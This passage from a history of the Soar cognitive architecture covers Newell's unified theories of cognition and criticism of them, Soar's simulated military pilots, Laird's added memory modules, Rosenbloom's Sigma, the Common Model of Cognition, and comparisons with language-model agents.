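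Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom proposed limiting what working memory could express by allowing each object only one value per attribute. Instead of four "neighbours", a place would have one place to the north, one to the south, and so on. Each condition then has at most one match once the previous conditions have matched, so the work of matching a rule grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. However, the chunks are narrower. A rule that refers to the place to the north does not cover the other three directions, as a rule that refers to a neighbour would, so the system has to learn more rules.

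Robert Doorenbos, another student whom Rosenbloom co-advised, improved the matching algorithm so that Soar could handle a large number of rules. For his 1995 thesis, he ran Soar systems that had each learned more than 100,000 rules, far more than the Instructable Production System project had aimed for twenty years earlier.

### Unified Theories of Cognition

All this evidence concerned Soar as an artificial intelligence system. In the 1987 article, whose text dates from December 1986, Laird and his co-authors wrote that they also intended Soar as the basis for a psychological theory, but that this side was "not yet well developed". In spring 1987, Newell gave the William James Lectures at Harvard and made Soar his main example of a theory of the whole human mind. He published the lectures in 1990 as *Unified Theories of Cognition*.

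Newell argued that psychology had collected a huge number of reliable findings and many small theories to explain them, but had no theory that unified them. His solution was a theory of the whole cognitive architecture, and Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) explain the reasoning in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*. Psychologists usually study memory, perception or decision making separately, yet almost anything a person does involves all of them, so a theory of one can go wrong by leaving the others vague. A theory of the architecture has to specify the complete system, so each part limits what the theorist can assume about the rest. The paper lists ten requirements for such an architecture, including acting in real time, using language, learning continuously and having a sense of self.

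To connect Soar with experiments on people, Newell estimated that a decision takes around a tenth of a second and a simple operator around one second. The number of steps in a Soar model then predicts how long a person should take. Rosenbloom's thesis had used the same approach for the arrangement of buttons and lights, and Newell included that work among his examples. The book also covers typing, memory for short lists, syllogisms and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT.

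The lectures drew attention beyond AI. The journal *Science* ran two articles about them in 1988, after which Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, phoned Rosenbloom to learn more about Soar. Crick had begun to think about consciousness. In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, the philosopher Suppes praised the "audacity and sweep" of Newell's book but disagreed with parts of it. He began his commentary with the claim that people represent every task as a problem space. In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a set of reviews, including Michael Arbib's *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1993) and others by Marvin Minsky and Daniel Dennett. Newell had died the year before, so Rosenbloom and Laird answered the reviewers in *On Unified Theories of Cognition* (1993).

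Rosenbloom had already found that psychologists were hard to convince. He held a joint post in computer science and psychology at Stanford, but by 1987 it was clear that the psychology department did not want to keep him. He thinks this may have been because he ran no experiments on people and his work was only abstractly connected to models of human thought. That year he moved to the University of Southern California, where he continued to work on Soar.

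### The Soar Papers

The project grew quickly. In 1984, three people wrote the first paper on chunking in Soar. Three years later, the survey of Soar's learning by Steier and colleagues had ten authors. The group held its sixth workshop in 1989, and by the early 1990s the community included more than a hundred researchers on several continents.

*The Soar papers* (Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell, 1993) collects 63 articles in two volumes totalling more than 1,400 pages. They appear in order of publication, and an introduction groups them by topic. The first articles describe the systems that led to Soar. Others cover the architecture and its implementation, practical applications, psychological models, assessments of Soar as a whole, and capabilities such as planning, learning and interaction with the outside world.

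The psychological work also continued after Newell's death. Laird, Lehman and colleagues organised a symposium in his memory, *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (1993), which Rosenbloom chaired. Mark Wiesmeyer presented a model of how people shift attention without moving their eyes, and Richard Lewis presented one of how they understand sentences. Different researchers were now modelling quite separate abilities on the same architecture, as Newell had hoped. But a hundred people using a theory is weak evidence that it is true, and most of the papers came from people within the project.

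### The case against Soar as a theory of the mind

The most thorough criticism came from two psychologists in London, Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They accepted that a unified theory was possible but found Newell's arguments for his approach inadequate. They also argued that he had not shown how Soar would avoid the difficulties of psychology's earlier grand theories. In the 1930s Clark Hull and his rivals each tried to explain behaviour in general from a few principles of learning, and years of experiments failed to settle which of them was right.

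Their other general objection concerns what psychologists call irrelevant specification. To make a theory run as a computer program, the modeller must settle thousands of details, many of which have nothing to do with psychology. Soar, for example, orders a rule's conditions to make matching faster. If the program then behaves like a person, it is hard to tell which details are responsible. If it does not, the modeller can change a detail and keep the theory. A failed prediction in Soar is also hard to interpret because either the architecture or the rules that the modeller writes for each task may have caused it.

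Newell had anticipated part of this in his book. Drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he argued that when a theory this broad first makes a wrong prediction, scientists should correct and extend it rather than discard it, and judge it by whether it goes on explaining more. He also expected the theory's breadth to constrain modellers, since a change that fixed one model could break several others that ran on the same architecture.

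That defence works only if the architecture stays much the same from one model to the next and limits what each modeller can do. Soar's designers knew this was hard to check. In 1989 Newell and colleagues had written that an architecture's effects on behaviour are hard to see because the programs running on it obscure them, and that comparing two architectures is harder still. Cooper and Shallice's objection is therefore serious for Soar as an account of human thought, but much less so for Soar as a design for an intelligent machine, which can succeed whether or not people work the same way.

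## Leaving Soar, and its standing as a path to general intelligence, 1995–2026

While Cooper and Shallice were questioning Soar as a theory of the mind, its developers were using it to fly simulated aircraft. From 1992, Laird's group at the University of Michigan and Rosenbloom's at the University of Southern California built automatic pilots for the US military's simulated battles, in a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

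### Simulated pilots and commanders

Earlier simulated forces were only partly automatic and behaved in a regimented way. The Soar groups ran a separate copy of Soar for each pilot and for some of the commanders, and modelled the messages between them. Both groups began with planes. Rosenbloom's then switched to helicopters, and later to groups of helicopters with their commanders.

Impasses let a pilot break a large action into smaller ones. For example, a pilot that selects the operator "intercept the enemy aircraft" carries it out in a subgoal, using smaller operators such as turning towards the target. If new orders arrive and the pilot drops the interception, the subgoal disappears too.

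Soar's most dramatic use came in 1997, in a military exercise called Synthetic Theater of War. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the Michigan system flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours. Its pilots could coordinate with people and accept new orders in flight. Rosenbloom writes that key observers had the impression that a person was controlling each vehicle, though nobody seems to have measured this. Two days of continuous flying is good evidence that Soar could control many agents in real time, but weaker evidence of general intelligence, since the pilots only had to do one kind of job.

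Laird founded a company, SoarTech, to continue this work. Rosenbloom came out of the work "rather a basket case", ambivalent about the application and with his basic research stalled. He told Brain Inspired that the simulations were the right thing to do with Soar but took him away from the research he liked, finding new principles for the architecture. The pilots needed a working system, and getting it to that point took all of his group's energy. He now thinks his dislike of applications was also a disadvantage, because studying them closely can reveal what an architecture lacks.

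### The dead end

People kept finding new uses for Soar, but Rosenbloom felt the architecture had stopped improving. He knew something was missing but not what. He also wanted to keep the early design's uniformity, with one mechanism for each job, but could find no way to extend Soar within that limit.

Rosenbloom spent a sabbatical trying to model emotion, partly because of his own state of mind. He produced only a rough model of frustration, in which each impasse leads to a subgoal that reaches another impasse, and so on without progress. He has since said that anger changes how a person thinks and is more than a symbol in working memory. This may explain the difficulty, since Soar's rules could record that an agent was angry but could not change how the architecture worked.

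Rosenbloom left the project in about 1998, burned out, and spent the next decade mostly scouting new research directions for his institute. He led the writing of the proposal that created the university's Institute for Creative Technologies, which the US Army funded, but he declined a leading role there. The researchers who moved there built their first virtual humans on Soar.

### Laird's solution: more modules

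Laird got past the dead end by giving up Soar's uniformity. Soar could already learn facts through data chunking, but only by interrupting its other work. Laird added separate memories for facts and events, along with reinforcement learning and mental imagery.

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, illustrates the new design with a short exercise. Imagine the word "WOW" and turn it upside down. Then say when you last saw that person's sister. A Soar agent does this as follows:

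1. Its imagery system rotates the word and recognises the result as "MOM".
2. Semantic memory, which holds facts, supplies the meaning of the word and identifies the mother's sister.
3. Episodic memory, which holds the agent's experiences, finds the most recent meeting with her.

Rules still direct the whole process. They retrieve a fact or an episode by placing a partial description of it in working memory, and the relevant memory returns the best match. Semantic memory favours items the agent has used recently or often, or that are linked to what it is considering, so an agent in a canoe is more likely to take "bank" to mean a riverbank. Episodic memory records the agent's situation after every decision, storing only what has changed to save space.

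Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, works through rules that give an operator a numerical value. The value estimates the future reward from choosing that operator. After each choice Soar adjusts it, in one of the two methods it supports, by the formula

Q ← Q + η(r + γQ′ − Q)

where Q is the operator's value, r is the reward just received, Q′ is the value of the next operator selected, γ is a discount on later rewards, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose a robot values turning left at 2 and receives no reward for it, but the turn leads to a move worth 6. If γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, the value of turning left rises to 2 + 0.1 × (5.4 − 2) = 2.34. Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences do not settle the choice. A programmer can therefore forbid collisions with an ordinary rule and let the robot learn the rest.

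The new mechanisms can work together. For example, when Soar works out an operator's value by looking ahead, chunking can store that value in a rule that reinforcement learning then refines. But chunking cannot learn from a subgoal in which Soar made decisions by numerical value, because the same subgoal might produce a different result next time. The early design had fewer problems of this kind because it had fewer mechanisms to reconcile.

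### Rosenbloom's solution: Sigma

In about 2008 Rosenbloom returned to cognitive architectures and began Sigma. In a 2013 interview with a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, MIRI's *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, he named five lessons from Soar that had shaped it:

1. Researchers should build whole architectures. Work on one ability at a time can produce designs that suit that ability but lead no further towards general intelligence.
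2. A few general mechanisms should produce many abilities in combination. Before adding a mechanism, a designer should find out what the existing ones can do together.
3. The system has to run fast enough for complex experiments to give feedback on the design.
4. Control should have three nested loops, for reacting, deliberating and reflecting, and something like chunking should turn the results of the slow loops into fast reactions.
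5. The mechanisms of early, uniform Soar were not powerful enough for a complete mind.

Laird had drawn the last conclusion too, and had added modules. Rosenbloom looked for mechanisms that were just as few but more general, and found them in probabilistic graphical models. These break a large calculation about uncertain quantities into small linked ones. Suppose x, y and z can each take ten values, and the plausibility of any combination is

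f(x, y, z) = g(x, y) × h(y, z)

To find how plausible each value of y is overall, a program could add up f for all 1,000 combinations. But x appears only in g and z only in h, so the program can sum each table separately and multiply the results:

F(y) = Σₓ g(x, y) × Σ_z h(y, z)

This uses only the 200 entries in the two tables. With more variables the saving can be enormous.

The same tables can express all-or-nothing rules, using entries of 0 or 1, and probabilities, using values in between. Sigma therefore has a single long-term memory that can hold rules, facts, experiences and even neural networks, and a single learning mechanism that adjusts the numbers gradually. Sigma kept Soar's impasses. Rosenbloom's small group used it for speech recognition, mental imagery and eventually emotion, where he had failed with Soar.

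But Sigma never learned new rules from experience. Rosenbloom tried repeatedly to add chunking, the learning mechanism he had brought to Soar, and calls his failure to do so perhaps his biggest with the architecture. In Soar, chunking only has to turn rules into another rule. Sigma's memory is more general, so a subgoal may mix rules with probabilities and other structures, and he could not find a general way to summarise them all.

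### The Common Model of Cognition

Rosenbloom and Laird worked together again on the Common Model of Cognition, an attempt to state what researchers agree a humanlike mind must contain. It grew out of a 2013 symposium where Christian Lebiere, who works on the rival architecture ACT-R, presented a list of shared assumptions that drew surprising agreement. The three published the model in 2017. It has a working memory, separate long-term memories for skills and facts, and modules for perception and action. It selects one action at a time, about every 50 milliseconds in people.

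Nobody can run the Common Model as a program, but a team led by Andrea Stocco compared its layout with brain scans and found that it predicted the connections between brain circuits better than two standard designs from neuroscience. The agreement among its three authors is weaker evidence for the model, since all of them trained at Carnegie Mellon. They left out reflection on one's own thinking because they saw no consensus about it, so the model lacks Soar's most distinctive idea, the subgoal that arises from an impasse.

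### How close Soar has come

In 2022 Laird rated Soar against 15 capabilities that he thought a humanlike agent needs, nine of which came from a list by Newell. He gave it eight passes, five partial passes and two failures.

The case for Soar as a path to general intelligence rests on what one fixed architecture can already do. It has controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, and some agents have run for 30 days without interruption. It can hold millions of rules, facts and episodes and still respond in real time. An agent called Rosie learns games and household procedures from a person who explains them in restricted English, which is close to the goal of the Instructable Production System project in 1975. Soar also learns while it works, and a programmer can read the rules it learns.

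The two failures are serious, however. Soar agents have no explicit sense of self and no large store of common sense. Laird does not know whether the second gap comes from missing knowledge or a fault in the architecture. He also concedes that many of the passes show only that some agent has a capability, and that a harsher judge would call them partial. In his view, Soar's greatest shortcoming is that it cannot "bootstrap" itself from its architecture and some initial knowledge into an agent capable across many tasks. Even Rosie does not get far without close human guidance.

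The strongest argument against Soar is that after forty years it still depended on people to supply most of its knowledge, while neural networks had begun to acquire theirs from vast collections of text. Today's most general AI systems are large neural models or programs that rely on them. A single model can converse, write software and work on problems in most fields, which no Soar system has come close to doing. Soar may still contain mechanisms that such models need, but on its own it has fallen far behind them as a route to general intelligence.

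### Rosenbloom on neural networks and general AI

In the 2013 interview, Rosenbloom said that he had no particular expertise in the social effects of general AI. He questioned whether machines could greatly exceed people in general intelligence, since evolution may already have made people nearly optimal for their environment. But he thought that subjugating machines with human-level intelligence would be a new form of slavery and would degrade both them and us.

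By the time Brain Inspired released its interview with Rosenbloom on 16 January 2023, he had tried ChatGPT. He understood the technology but could not see how it produced such good answers. "It's like magic," he said. Neural networks had progressed far beyond the point where he had expected them to level off. He called large models the best approximation yet to the subconscious. They had absorbed something of almost everything people have written down, but could not detect their own errors. He thought full intelligence would need further capabilities and was sure that developers would try to add them. He pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search through a problem space with a neural network used as a kind of memory.

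Rosenbloom's fullest assessment came in October 2025, in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*. He compared theories based on architectures like Soar with theories based on large language models, judging each kind first as a bare architecture and then as a full system that includes its knowledge.

| Criterion | Bare architecture | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: does it match the facts about minds? | Hard to judge for either | Possible to judge for both; generative systems are easier to compare on shared tests |
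| Lawfulness: does it consist of clear, general principles? | Generative ahead | Cognitive ahead |
| Usability: can people understand it and get answers from it? | Generative ahead overall, but less complete | Cognitive ahead overall, but less complete |
| Beauty: does it get a great deal from a little, and clearly? | Cognitive covers more abilities; generative is clearer | Generative covers more problems; cognitive is clearer |
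| Comprehensiveness: does it cover everything a mind does? | Cognitive ahead | Generative ahead |

The verdicts often reverse between the columns because the two kinds of theory are complex in different places. A few equations describe a language model's architecture, while Soar's takes many pages. But people can read the rules that make up Soar's knowledge, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a language model's. Rosenbloom thinks language models make false statements partly because what they learn lacks clear principles. He suggests that combining the two approaches may be one way to get a complete architecture with broad knowledge.

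The comparison includes no measurements, and Rosenbloom has spent his career on one of the two approaches it compares. He found that generative architectures lacked learning during use and deliberate reasoning, apart from limited additions. Leading models now reason at length before they answer, so his criticism about reasoning still applies to the bare network but much less to the systems people use. Language models are also closer to his own ideal than today's Soar in one respect, because they get a very wide range of abilities from a few simple mechanisms.

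### Do language-model agents use Soar's ideas?

Developers have added some of the missing capabilities by building agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running code, and receives the result. Many agents have memories, plan and recover from errors, which makes them look like cognitive architectures.

Some of the similarities between language agents and Soar come from borrowing. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) cites the early Soar papers and applies ideas from cognitive science to the design of agents. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that designs from cognitive science and older AI have already begun to appear in agents. But a similar design may only mean that two groups faced the same problem.

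Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, tried to separate the two explanations. They compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems. For each similarity, they asked whether the modern developers had named the older architecture as a source. They often found independent solutions to the same problem. The closest matches to Soar each cover part of what it does:

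- PALADIN identifies the type of error a tool has produced and looks up a way to recover.
- Shepherd lets an agent try something on a separate branch and undo it.
- Reflexion uses an agent's failures to change what it does later.

Fan and Lan classed these as similarities of structure or function, without documented borrowing from Soar. No system they reviewed had Soar's full sequence of recognising a type of impasse, resolving it in a protected subgoal, and storing the solution as a rule with only the conditions it depended on. Reflexion, for example, keeps written notes on its failures, which the language model has to read and interpret again, whereas a chunk, Soar's stored rule, fires without being reinterpreted. The review covers a limited set of systems, and its classifications are provisional because a single person made them. It also does not show that agents would work better with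 the full sequence.

A few researchers have connected language models to Soar itself. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products or other items, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse. Chunking, Soar's learning mechanism since the 1980s, then turns the answer into a permanent rule. This may save Soar from repeating the query, but it can also make bad advice permanent.

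*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write Soar rules that people would otherwise have to write by hand. One model turns an English description into rules, Soar runs them, and another model reviews the results and suggests improvements. The task was the water-jug puzzle, in which a player measures out an exact amount of water by filling, emptying and pouring between jugs of different sizes. The method produced working rules more than 86 per cent of the time, and the solutions took on average about twice as many decisions as the best possible ones. However, the models could consult Soar's tutorial material, which includes worked solutions to this puzzle, so the result does not show that they could write rules for an unfamiliar task.
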